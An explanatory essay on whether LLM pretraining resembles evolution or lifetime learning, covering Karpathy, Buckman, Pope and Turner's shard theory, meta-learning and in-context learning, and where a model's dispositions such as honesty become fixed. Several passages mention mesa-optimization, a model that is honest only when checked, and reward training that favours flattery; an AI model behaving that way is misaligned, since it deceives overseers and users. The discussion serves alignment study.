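# Evolution or lifetime learning: which is the better comparison for pretraining, and where a model's dispositions get fixed

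## Evolution, lifetime learning and the stages of model training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words of text, and later stages turn it into an assistant. Most of what the model brings to those later stages comes from pretraining, and researchers trying to understand it have often compared it to biological processes. Some liken it to evolution, which shapes what an animal is born with, and others to what an animal learns during its life. Some doubt that either comparison helps.

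A foal standing up and a child learning to read illustrate the difference between evolution and lifetime learning. According to *Neonatal Handling Affects Durably Bonding and Social Development*, foals left undisturbed with their mothers first stood between 16 and 111 minutes after birth. A foal can move about with reasonable coordination within hours, which leaves little time for practice. Reading takes much longer to learn. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) point out in *The reading brain* that writing is only about 5,000 years old, so evolution is unlikely to have prepared a brain circuit for reading, and each child has to build one through long practice. Seymour, Aro and Erskine (2003), in *Foundation literacy acquisition in European orthographies*, found that children in most European countries read accurately and fluently at a basic level before the end of their first school year, while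 children learning to read English take more than twice as long. *GraphoGame*, an article on literacy teaching, puts the time needed to master the English writing system at two to three years.

A language model starts with less than either of them. Its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, usually begin as random values. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that models "literally start as random weights", whereas a human brain starts with regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. In one partial exception, the Korean company Upstage copied about 2.3 per cent of a new model's weights (5.69 billion of 250 billion) from the model's predecessor, according to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

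The choice of comparison matters in practice, for example to a developer who wants a model to stay honest even when lying would benefit it. If pretraining is like evolution, the model's inclinations may already be in place when pretraining ends, and the developer should focus on the pretraining text. If pretraining is more like growing up and going to school, inclinations may depend more on rewards, which developers mostly introduce later. If neither comparison holds, the developer can't rely on biology, and only experiments on models can show when inclinations form.

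### One process inside another

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, described two nested optimization processes in animals. The outer one runs over generations, as animals with some genomes leave more offspring than others and their genes spread. The inner one runs within a single life, as experience changes the connections between neurons. Evolution acts on those connections only indirectly, by changing the genes that specify rules for wiring. The wiring shapes both what the animal can do at birth and what it can learn afterwards. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are.

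AI safety researchers mostly know this structure from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They called the training process the base optimizer. They called the trained model a mesa-optimizer if it itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They illustrated this with evolution, which selects roughly for genetic fitness and produced human brains that pursue aims of their own. The gap between the two objectives is the starting point for a well-known argument about misaligned AI. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues called the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

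Their definition is narrow because it requires internal search. A broader pair of terms suits the comparison with animals better. An outer optimizer is a process that selects or adjusts a system that then learns by itself, and an inner learner is the system it produces. A brain that only formed habits, without searching over plans, would be an inner learner but not a mesa-optimizer.

Engineers can also build the arrangement on purpose, a technique known as meta-learning. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, wanted a network that could pick up an artificial language from a few examples. They copied the network, trained the copy on strings from one language and tested it on further strings from the same language. The copy's errors then told them how to adjust the original's starting weights so that the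 next copy would learn better. They repeated this over many languages. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used a related method, which they wrote as:

min over θ, α of E[ L_test(θ′) ], where θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ)

Here θ is the starting weights, α is a learned step size for each weight, and E is the average over many tasks. The second expression is the inner learner's training step on one task. The first is the outer optimizer, which searches for the starting weights and step sizes that make such steps most useful. Ordinary pretraining has no inner step of this kind. It lowers prediction error on text, and any effect it has on a model's later learning is, as McCoy and Griffiths put it, an indirect by-product.

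### From random weights to an assistant

The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of six open models, have published their whole training sequence, which makes it a convenient example. The largest model, as the K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, reported, went through pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. The text included web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature. At each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes the weights to reduce the loss

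−log p(next token | preceding tokens)

which is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. The text supplies the entire signal. Nothing in this loss rewards a true statement over a false one, except in so far as true statements are easier to predict.

Midtraining keeps the same objective as pretraining but changes the data. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens at this stage, with more long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) noted in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that the term has no standard definition. They used it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialized data with general text. Midtraining largely serves to prepare the model for later training. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), pretraining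 includes almost no examples of agents at work. The paper compares two versions of one model that received the same fine-tuning, one of them after an additional 500 billion tokens of midtraining. That version scored 64.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and the other scored 60.7.

Post-training still updates the weights, but the training signal changes, and the target is now behaviour that a developer has chosen. The K2 Team trained a separate copy of its largest model in each of five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in an environment such as a sandbox or a search engine, an automatic verifier scored the outcome, and the update made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations to close the remaining gaps. Other developers also use human preferences between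 answers.

This last stage uses relatively few tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model family, gives up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining, followed by 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training at 45 billion, less than one per cent of the total. However, a small amount of well-aimed training may still change behaviour a great deal.

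Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and only the context changes. The model can still adapt to what is in its prompt, which is called in-context learning, but the adaptation disappears with the prompt. No outside signal corrects the model along the way. Amodei recalled giving an early model a list of house prices and floor areas, which the model continued by performing a rough linear regression. Artificial networks built to resemble the brain more closely can learn in a similar way. In *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks*, an outer loop sets the network's parameters, and the network then learns new tasks through its changing activity alone.

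In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, compared what a model keeps in its weights to a hazy recollection and what it has in context to working memory. Patel, who was interviewing him for *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, offered a rough calculation for one version of Meta's Llama 3. Its weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of pretraining text, while its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for each token in the prompt, about 35 million times as much.

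### Priors and where to put them

A prior is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others before it sees the data at hand. Bayes' rule gives the idea an exact form:

p(h|D) ∝ p(D|h) p(h)

The prior p(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h before the data D arrive. The likelihood p(D|h) measures how well h predicts those data. Together they determine how strongly the learner should believe h after seeing the data. Zador illustrates why the prior matters by asking what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. A straight line gives 10, but a more complicated curve can pass through the same four points and give 42. Both hypotheses fit the data perfectly, so the learner needs a prior preference for simple rules to choose 10.

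Enough evidence can overturn a prior. Suppose a learner starts out treating one hypothesis as 1,000 times more likely than its rival, and each new observation is twice as probable under the rival. After ten observations, the evidence favours the rival by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which is just enough to outweigh the prior. But if both hypotheses predict every observation equally well, no amount of data will change their relative odds. For example, checked answers can't distinguish a model that is honest from one that is honest only when someone checks, because both would give the same answers.

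A neural network contains no explicit list of hypotheses with probabilities attached, so machine learning researchers use the looser term "inductive bias". Bencomo and colleagues define it as the factors other than the data that influence the solutions a network finds. A designer can introduce an inductive bias through the architecture. For example, convolutional networks process every part of an image with the same small filters, and need less data to classify images than networks without that structure.

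The initial weights offer another, surprisingly flexible route. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models of four architectures. When learning a concept from five pictures, randomly initialized networks reached between 64 and 72 per cent accuracy, depending on architecture, even after 200 training steps. With meta-learned starting weights and learning rates, all four architectures reached between 82 and 86 per cent after a single step. However, every architecture failed badly on tasks far from those in its meta-training.

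The objective or reward also biases what a learner concludes from its data. To represent the numbers 1, 1 and 10 with a single number, a learner that minimizes squared error chooses the mean, 4, while one that minimizes absolute error chooses the median, 1.

Designers can also build in a prior through the choice and order of data. For example, they can add distorted copies of images to a training set so that a classifier learns to ignore the distortion. Liu and colleagues found that order mattered when they added code to the training of small language models at different times. A large share of code worked well early on, but a smaller share worked better when code was introduced later, and raising the share could not make up for the delay. Whether data counts as part of the prior depends on the stage of training. Pretraining text is data during pretraining, but its effects are part of the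 prior by the start of post-training.

### Innate traits and what they consist of

An innate trait is present, or develops reliably, without the animal learning it from relevant experience, but it can still change. For example, newborn foals took considerably longer to stand and suckle when researchers separated them from their mothers and handled them. Birth is also not a natural starting point. According to *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*, the timing of a mammal's first unsupported step tracks the maturity of its brain, and sheep and elk can run early because evolution has lengthened gestation, so their young are born at a later point in brain development.

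Built-in features of a model differ in the same way. Training normally leaves the architecture fixed but changes the initial weights. In a test on a slightly smaller model, the weights that Upstage carried over cut the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss by a factor of about 1.7. Upstage then trained Solar Open 2 itself on roughly 12 trillion tokens, any of which could alter what the model had inherited.

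It also matters whether knowledge, learning ability or a disposition is built in. Knowledge covers facts and skills, such as where the fruit trees grow or how a Python function works. Learning ability is how quickly a system picks up something new, and which things it picks up easily. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as telling the truth or seeking power. A system can have one of these without the others, so a model may know a lot about fraud without having any tendency to commit it.

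A comparison can therefore hold for one of them and fail for another. Patel objected to Karpathy that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, since it also builds the circuits that make in-context learning possible. If Karpathy is right, the parallel with evolution is stronger for learning ability than for knowledge. The exchange does not settle whether the parallel holds for dispositions.

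The table sets out the main proposals in simplified form. Midtraining goes with pretraining, since the two share an objective.

| Proposal | Pretraining | Post-training | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining does evolution's job | Evolution of a brain that can learn | Learning during a life | Learning during a life, over short spans |
| Pretraining is lifetime learning | Growing up and schooling | Further training | Working memory |
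| Evolution mainly supplied reward functions | Learning during a life | Designed rewards in place of inborn ones | Short-term learning |
| Amodei's intermediate position | Between evolution and human learning | The same, for reinforcement learning | Between long-term and short-term learning |
| Biology has no counterpart | None | None | None |

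## The view that pretraining does evolution's job

Karpathy made the case for the evolution comparison in October 2025, while answering Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton wants AI systems to learn as he thinks animals do, from their own experience, without a long first stage of imitating human text. He regards a pretrained model as tainted by human bias even when it serves only as a starting point. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) replied that animals don't start from scratch either, and he called pretraining "our crappy evolution". Evolution gives animals a powerful starting point, and engineers, who can't rerun evolution, use internet text to give their models one.

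### The cold-start problem

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever actions led to a reward, so it needs some successes to begin with. A simple version of the update to a network's weights θ is:

Δθ = η R ∇ log π(actions)

Here η is a small step size, R is the reward for one attempt, and π(actions) is the probability the network gave to the actions it took. If every attempt fails, R is always zero and the weights never change. Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, with 20 options each time. A network choosing at random succeeds about once in 10 trillion attempts. A network that already picks the right option 80 per cent of the time succeeds about once in nine attempts, often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

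Karpathy ran into this problem at OpenAI while working on an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, for a project called Universe. An agent that presses keys and clicks more or less at random almost never earns a reward. He told Patel that more computing power would not have helped, because the network lacked useful internal representations of what was on the screen. He now thinks the project came far too early and that the field's work on game-playing agents in the same period was also a misstep. Developers now build computer-using agents from language models, which already have those representations.

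Karpathy's example is a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner would, it "wouldn't get very far at all". He concludes that evolution has encoded a good deal of the skill in the zebra's DNA. He thinks much of what people call learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and the rest resembles fine-tuning.

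Pretraining suits the cold start because text gives the model an error signal at every token. In reinforcement learning on a maths problem, the model may write a long solution and receive a single mark at the end. Training then strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns, which Karpathy calls "sucking supervision through a straw".

The argument shows that a learner in a complicated world needs a good starting point, but not that the starting point has to come from human text. Karpathy calls pretraining only "one candidate solution". Sutton is trying another at Oak Lab, which he co-founded to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

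### Patel's objection

Patel objected that evolution supplies a way of finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. He based this partly on the size of the genome, which is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy agreed that DNA must encode learning algorithms that take over after birth. Patel also suggested that the comparison might still hold if pretraining builds something that is better at learning, in addition to storing facts. Karpathy similarly replied that pretraining builds circuits for in-context learning, though he called this unrelated to its storing of facts.

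The objection also rests on a disputed view of evolution. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares Patel's view. Replying to CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, he wrote that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He contrasted this with the view of the psychologist Steven Pinker and others, who think such learning plays a smaller role. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with Patel directly in his commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, where he wrote that evolution provides a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, using remarkably little data. The zebra example supports Mowshowitz's view, since running is a skill and a zebra has it almost at once.

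### How predicting text can produce a learner

Karpathy's reply depends on pretraining producing a learner, although learning is not part of the training objective. Pretraining can produce one because of what makes text predictable.

A model can predict some tokens, such as the word after "the capital of France is", from stored facts alone. Others depend on the document. A novel may have a character whose name appears nowhere else, and a table may follow a rule that its author never states. The weights can't store these answers in advance, because the answers change from one document to the next. But a procedure for finding the pattern in the earlier text and continuing it helps in nearly every document. Training strengthens any circuit that performs some of this procedure, because the circuit lowers the loss.

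As a simple case, suppose every training document records the flips of a different bent coin, with all degrees of bias equally common. Memorizing old coins doesn't help, because the next document will have a new one. A network gets the lowest average loss if, after k heads in n flips, it gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). After seven heads in ten flips, that is two thirds. Such a network has learned how to learn about coins, and it can estimate a new coin's bias with its weights fixed.

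The same holds for documents in general. If h stands for the rule behind a document, the best possible prediction is:

p(next | context) = Σ_h p(next | h, context) p(h | context)

The last factor is the learner's belief about the rule after reading the context, which can be calculated with Bayes' theorem. The prior is how common each rule was in the training text. Pretraining could therefore do for in-context learning what Karpathy thinks evolution did for animals, by setting what the learner expects before it reads the context. Real models only approximate this ideal, and the formula doesn't explain how.

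Karpathy suspects that they may run something like a small gradient descent inside the network. He recalled a paper in which researchers trained a network on pairs of numbers x and y that lay on a line, and found signs of gradient descent in its workings. They also set a network's weights by hand so that it would carry out the procedure. A little algebra shows why this is possible. To fit y = wx to some examples, a learner can start at w = 0 and take one gradient step on half the squared error. This gives:

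w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ

prediction for a new x = η Σ (x · xᵢ) yᵢ

The second line adds up the earlier y values, each weighted by the product of its own x and the new x. The simplest version of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens, can compute a sum of this form. With the examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and a step size of 1/14, the prediction for x = 5 is 10, which is correct. The fitted w exists only in the network's temporary activity.

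Fitting lines is very different from modeling language, and Karpathy himself said "Who knows how in-context learning works". Some researchers have also asked whether it is learning at all. De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that mathematically it is, but notes that models rely on prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt, without explicitly encoding what they observe.

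### The cognitive core

If pretraining gives a model both facts and the ability to learn, a developer might keep the ability and discard most of the facts. Karpathy wants to do this, and calls what would remain the "cognitive core". He imagines a model of perhaps a billion parameters that reasons well, detects when it lacks information and looks it up. He thinks people benefit from being poor at memorizing, because it forces them to find general patterns. A language model, by contrast, can recite a random string after one or two training passes over it.

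His evidence that knowledge hinders models came from nanochat, his small program that covers every step of building a chatbot. He had written his own routine for synchronizing eight processors during training. The coding models he tried repeatedly suggested the standard tool instead, even though his routine was already in the code. In terms of Bayes' rule, the ordinary code they were trained on had given them a strong prior, and his file was not enough evidence to overcome it.

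A cognitive core would come closer to what Patel thinks evolution supplies. Mowshowitz predicts that the idea will fail, because he sees knowledge as part of thinking. He wrote that an equally clever version of himself who knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb". Karpathy's example has become weaker evidence since the interview. In a February 2026 post quoted in Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically work" since December. He credited their quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity, and said nothing about their knowing less. A model can evidently have a strong prior from pretraining and still pay much better attention to the code at hand.

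### Buckman's version

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine learning researcher Jacob Buckman treats all training of the weights, including post-training, as evolution. On his account, only what a model does within its context corresponds to human learning. Karpathy also compares pretraining to evolution, but he leaves room for later reinforcement learning to be closer to what an animal does in its life.

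Buckman arrived at this by listing the ways training a network differs from human learning. Networks have separate phases of training and use. They need several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever encounters, and a large dataset to acquire a skill that a person could pick up from an explanation. Training on one skill can also wreck another. Buckman argues that training should instead be compared with evolution, which is also slow, uses a vast amount of experience, and can lose old abilities while gaining new ones. In-context learning looks much more like human learning, since a model can pick up a task from a few examples as it reads them.

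Karpathy's and Buckman's versions classify dispositions learned in post-training differently. If a developer rewards honesty at that stage, this resembles upbringing in Karpathy's version. In Buckman's, it is a late part of evolution, and the model's upbringing begins when a user types a prompt, so anything in the weights counts as innate, whichever stage put it there.

Buckman himself raised the difficulty that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn baby, which suggests that training packs more into weights than evolution packs into DNA. A greater problem is that what a model learns in context disappears with the context, whereas what a person learns one day usually helps the next. Karpathy told Patel that people seem to build up something like a context window during the day and then distil part of it into the brain's weights during sleep. He said language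 models have no such phase.

Developers can make up for some of this by having a model keep notes and reread them. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. If notes and long contexts are enough, Buckman's mapping becomes more convincing. But if lasting learning requires changing the weights, gradient descent will also have to do some of the learning that happens in a lifetime, and his division will no longer hold.

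### Same role or same mechanism

The cold-start argument requires only that pretraining and evolution play the same role. Each must be a long search that produces a starting point from which later learning is quick, whether the search works by mutation or by gradient descent. There is good evidence that pretraining makes later learning quick. Karpathy recalled being surprised that a little fine-tuning on conversations turned a text predictor into InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that still had its knowledge from pretraining.

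The claim that pretraining builds a learner requires a closer match with evolution, because the outer process must favour inner learners that learn better. Evolution does this whenever an animal that learns where the food is leaves more offspring. Pretraining does it in part, if each document is treated as a short life in which the early tokens are experience and the later ones are a test. However, a model can also lower its loss by memorizing facts, which weakens the pressure to learn from the early tokens. Pretraining also favours learning that helps within one document, which may be poor preparation for months in a job.

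Buckman goes further and points to a similarity of mechanism. Under certain assumptions, he notes, the expected change in a trait under evolution follows the gradient of fitness. Biologists write this as the first equation below, and the second is ordinary gradient descent:

Δz̄ = G ∂ ln W̄ / ∂z̄

Δθ = −η ∂L / ∂θ

z̄ is the population's average for a trait, W̄ is average fitness and G is the heritable variation in the trait. The first equation holds if the trait follows a bell curve and an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common its traits are. Both processes then take small steps in whichever direction brings the most immediate improvement. But evolution changes the genes that guide a brain's growth, while gradient descent changes the network itself. The equations also place no limits on what W̄ and L reward, and what they reward matters most for dispositions.

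Karpathy thinks evolution and language model training reward very different things. In a later essay, *The space of minds*, he wrote that natural selection gave animals strong innate drives for power, status and reproduction. Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then teaches them to guess what a task rewards, and testing on users favours flattery. So the fact that evolution made humans ambitious is weak evidence that pretraining gives a model ambitions of its own. A model could still pick up ambition by imitating ambitious people, but that argument depends on what the training text contains, not on a comparison with evolution.

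Even if pretraining plays the same role as evolution, a model's dispositions may not be fixed when pretraining ends. A newborn zebra is already inclined to follow its mother, but a model fresh from pretraining can continue either an honest person's letter or a swindler's. InstructGPT became an assistant quickly, which suggests that a good starting point can leave a model's behavior largely undetermined.

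## The view that pretraining is like learning within one lifetime

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, compare training a network with what a brain does during one life. They liken changes to a model's weights to changes in a person's synapses (the connections between neurons), and the pretraining text to a life's experience. They liken evolution to the work of AI researchers, who try out architectures, objectives and hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) and keep those that work. On this view, a genome and a training program each set up a learner, which then gets most of its knowledge from experience or data.

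Pope compared pretraining to human learning in an interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. The brain constantly predicts its next sensory inputs, and he thinks most human thought comes from this prediction. A smaller amount of reinforcement learning directs that thought towards useful ends. Language models are trained with the same mixture, but they predict text instead of sights and sounds. A brain's reward circuits work throughout life, while developers usually add rewards only at the end of training. Pope said that starting rewards only after childhood "would be absurd for a biological organism".

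### How much a child hears

Pretraining involves far more language than any child hears. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives 30 to 40 million words as a rough upper limit on what a child hears by age three, whereas even open models routinely train on trillions. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) notes that children process syntax much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. Models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently match people on any test of syntax. Models trained on 100 million words still do poorly in the same areas as those trained on 10 million, so more text of the same kind helps less than one might expect.

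Frank also found a difference in how learning speeds up. He fitted a statistical model to parents' reports on the vocabularies of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In simplified form, the odds that a child says a given word depend on the child's age t:

odds ∝ t^κ

If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. He then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, and the models' values of κ clustered around 1. Children may speed up because their brains mature, or because they use the language they already know to learn more. Frank's evidence comes from fitting curves to parents' reports, so it can't show which.

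Pope and Turner mainly want to explain how values form, and two learners could form values in the same way at very different speeds. But if a child learns efficiently partly because of what it inherits, pretraining has to supply that inheritance as well as what the child learns. This is close to Karpathy's reason for comparing pretraining with evolution.

### Changing genes and changing a network

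Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, based much of his case on what each process changes. Let θ stand for a brain's connections or a network's weights, and g for a genome:

learning in a life: θ ← θ + U_g(θ, experience)

training a network: θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ, data)

evolution: g ← g′, and θ starts again at θ₀(g′)

U_g is the learning rule that the genes set up, and θ₀(g′) is the brain a newborn starts with. Lifetime learning and gradient descent both change the learner itself. Evolution can favour genes whose carriers tended to learn useful things, but it can't copy what they learned into their children's brains. Pope adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could have valued it for its own sake, and natural selection had no variation in that trait to work on.

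A great deal of learning is lost this way. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), a later essay disputing a forecast that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives about 1.2 billion updates per person for each small change in the species' genes, and their results are lost when the person dies, apart from whatever culture passes on. By comparison, a well-known meta-learning method used only 10 to 40 times more computing on its inner loop than on its outer loop.

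Reasoning models complicate the comparison with lifetime learning, because they may write a very long chain of thought before their weights next change. A reader of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* asked whether this makes evolution the better comparison. Another replied that training can update the model on the contents of the chain, whereas evolution can't record what an animal saw. The model also keeps its earlier learning when it begins the next chain, while a newborn animal has to start again. A reward for the final answer alone resembles evolution's sparse feedback, but the update still acts on the weights that produced each step.

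Pope concludes that people tell us more than evolution does about how training produces values. Once we know a person's rewards, way of learning and experiences, he argues, knowing how evolution produced those rewards adds nothing:

P(values | rewards, learning rule, experience, evolution) = P(values | rewards, learning rule, experience)

There are also billions of people to study, each with somewhat different rewards and experiences, while the human species evolved only once. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* he gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight on this question, evolution 4 per cent, and other sources, such as economics and machine learning results, the remaining 36. He later said his weights had moved "quite a lot" towards machine learning results. By 2023 he was saying that human learning was more informative than evolution mainly because evolution was so uninformative.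 His argument against the evolution comparison is therefore stronger than his argument for the lifetime one.

### Why a concept has no fixed address

Turner (2022) argued in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that evolution can't determine most human values by having genes wire them in. To produce a fear of death directly, genes would have to specify a circuit that activates whenever a person thinks about death, and connect it to the neurons that represent death. But a child has to learn that concept, probably in a cortex whose connections start out largely random, so nobody can predict which neurons will represent it or how. The same problem applies to concepts such as "my friend" and "someone is cheating me".

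Turner compares this to an engineer who wants an AI to care about trees. Before training, no one knows which weights will represent trees, so the engineer can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and rewards the AI for thinking about it. The senses are easier for genes to reach, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. Genes could connect these cells to a crude detector for cute faces, and the detector to a reward. Turner infers that genes specify relatively simple things, such as the brain's learning architecture, its basic rewards and each region's learning settings.

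Concepts might still end up in similar places in different brains, because every child's brain learns to detect edges, then shapes, then people. Turner replied that people born blind develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual location of "person" would miss the concept in a blind person's brain, so blind people would lack whatever concern for others depended on it. He allowed that evolution might have found another kind of detector, but at first put the chance below 4 per cent.

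In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30 per cent because of *Gradient Routing* (2024), which describes a way to control where a network learns something. During training, a mask blocks the weight changes from a chosen type of data everywhere except in one region, so whatever the network learns from those data ends up there. If genes direct learning in the brain in a similar way, they could give some concepts a known location. He considers this possible but doesn't know whether it happens.

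According to a reply to Turner's post, animals regulated hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from those older systems. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can therefore trigger the chemistry of fear, although no gene specifies where the brain stores the idea of a weapon. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. Byrnes has a related proposal, which Pope accepts for cases such as a rat's craving for salt.

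### How care for family could form

Pope and Turner call their account of value formation shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives an example in its summary of the theory, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward system responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to tell a joke or spend time together. If this happens often enough, the person develops a "friendship" shard, which favours similar plans in future.

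Care for family could form in a similar way without any gene for recognizing relatives. Pope thinks infants probably look at face-like shapes more than at other things. In most homes, the faces they see most often belong to parents and siblings. Food, warmth and touch trigger inborn rewards while those people are around. The family members' faces and voices come to predict the rewards and then become rewarding in themselves, as a dog comes to like a sound that always precedes a treat.

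Meanwhile, the child's brain learns to predict the people around her, and so forms a concept of each of them. If she finds her brother's laughter pleasant and his crying unpleasant, her brain will strengthen the thoughts that led her to comfort him. She comes to care about him before she understands what a brother is. Her genes supply only an attention bias and some simple rewards, and the rest comes from growing up in an ordinary home.

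If this is right, care should depend more on growing up together than on shared genes. Another reply to Turner noted that sexual aversion between siblings can similarly fail to develop when they grow up apart. But its author took this as evidence that genes do reach learned concepts, by using familiarity as a rough stand-in for kinship. The pattern supports a role for upbringing, but it fits both accounts of what the genes do.

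Some social preferences seem to appear before rewards have had much time to shape them. For *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed five-day-old babies pairs of looping videos. One experiment contrasted a figure approaching another with a figure avoiding it, and two contrasted helping with hindering. The babies looked longer at the videos of approaching and helping, but only when the videos showed a social interaction. The experiments involved 90 newborns in total, according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*.

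Babies may look longer at something without valuing it, and shard theory already allows for an early attention bias. But a bias towards helping would be much more specific than a bias towards faces, so genes would have to specify more than Turner's argument suggests. Some studies of older babies also suggest a bias towards helping. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* describes an experiment in which five-month-olds reached for a helpful puppet more often than an unhelpful one. Its own eleven-month-olds looked more at helpers, but did not reliably evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* reviews ten years of studies repeated across many laboratories and reports that some findings about infants replicate well and others don't, so infant results need some caution.

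A different objection to shard theory, made in *The heritability of human values*, is that people's values partly reflect their genes. Filan raised a similar point with Pope in the AXRP interview, noting that twins raised apart often have similar preferences. Pope replied that he was "not arguing for a blank slatist interpretation" and that his starting guess for most behavioural traits was half genes and half environment. Genes could make one person's reward circuits respond more strongly to sugar than another's, and that person would probably grow up liking sweets more. He found religiosity harder to explain, but suggested that some people may find the feeling of awe more rewarding.

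This makes shard theory compatible with twin studies but harder to test. Almost any inherited difference in values could come from some inherited difference in rewards, so the heritability of a value is at most weak evidence against the theory. A better test would be to identify the reward in advance and predict which value it produces. The theory may also leave out part of human learning. *Shard Theory*, an essay that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that the theory does not address "top-down influences" on how people learn values.

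### What a developer would control

If values form mainly through experience, a developer should pay most attention to the training data and to which behaviour it rewards. Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that switching optimizers would barely affect how nice a language model is. He described architecture choices as "values neutral" in a way that data choices are not. He generally expects that training a model to do something in one situation makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. A developer who wants honesty should therefore include examples of honest behaviour in many kinds of situation in the training data, and avoid rewarding lies that please users.

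The order of experience would matter too, because a learner's existing values influence what it does next, and so which rewards it gets. Pope's example in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* is a button that would give a person the greatest possible reward but kill a family member. Most people wouldn't press it, because they already love their family. In that sense people are misaligned with their own reward systems, and Pope doesn't claim that the comparison makes alignment easy. A disposition that formed early might survive later training, which would help if an honest model were given a badly designed reward, but would be a problem if developers were trying to correct a dishonest one.

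Pretraining fits this account poorly in one respect. A child's actions affect what she experiences next (if she grabs a toy, her brother may laugh or cry), but during pretraining the next word in a document is the same whatever the model predicted. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train a small model with the 100 million or so words a child has encountered by age 13, but treats this as only a rough illustration, partly because children's experience is physical and interactive, while the model mostly reads text written for adults. Shard theory requires actions followed by rewards, so it describes reinforcement learning in post-training better than it describes pretraining.

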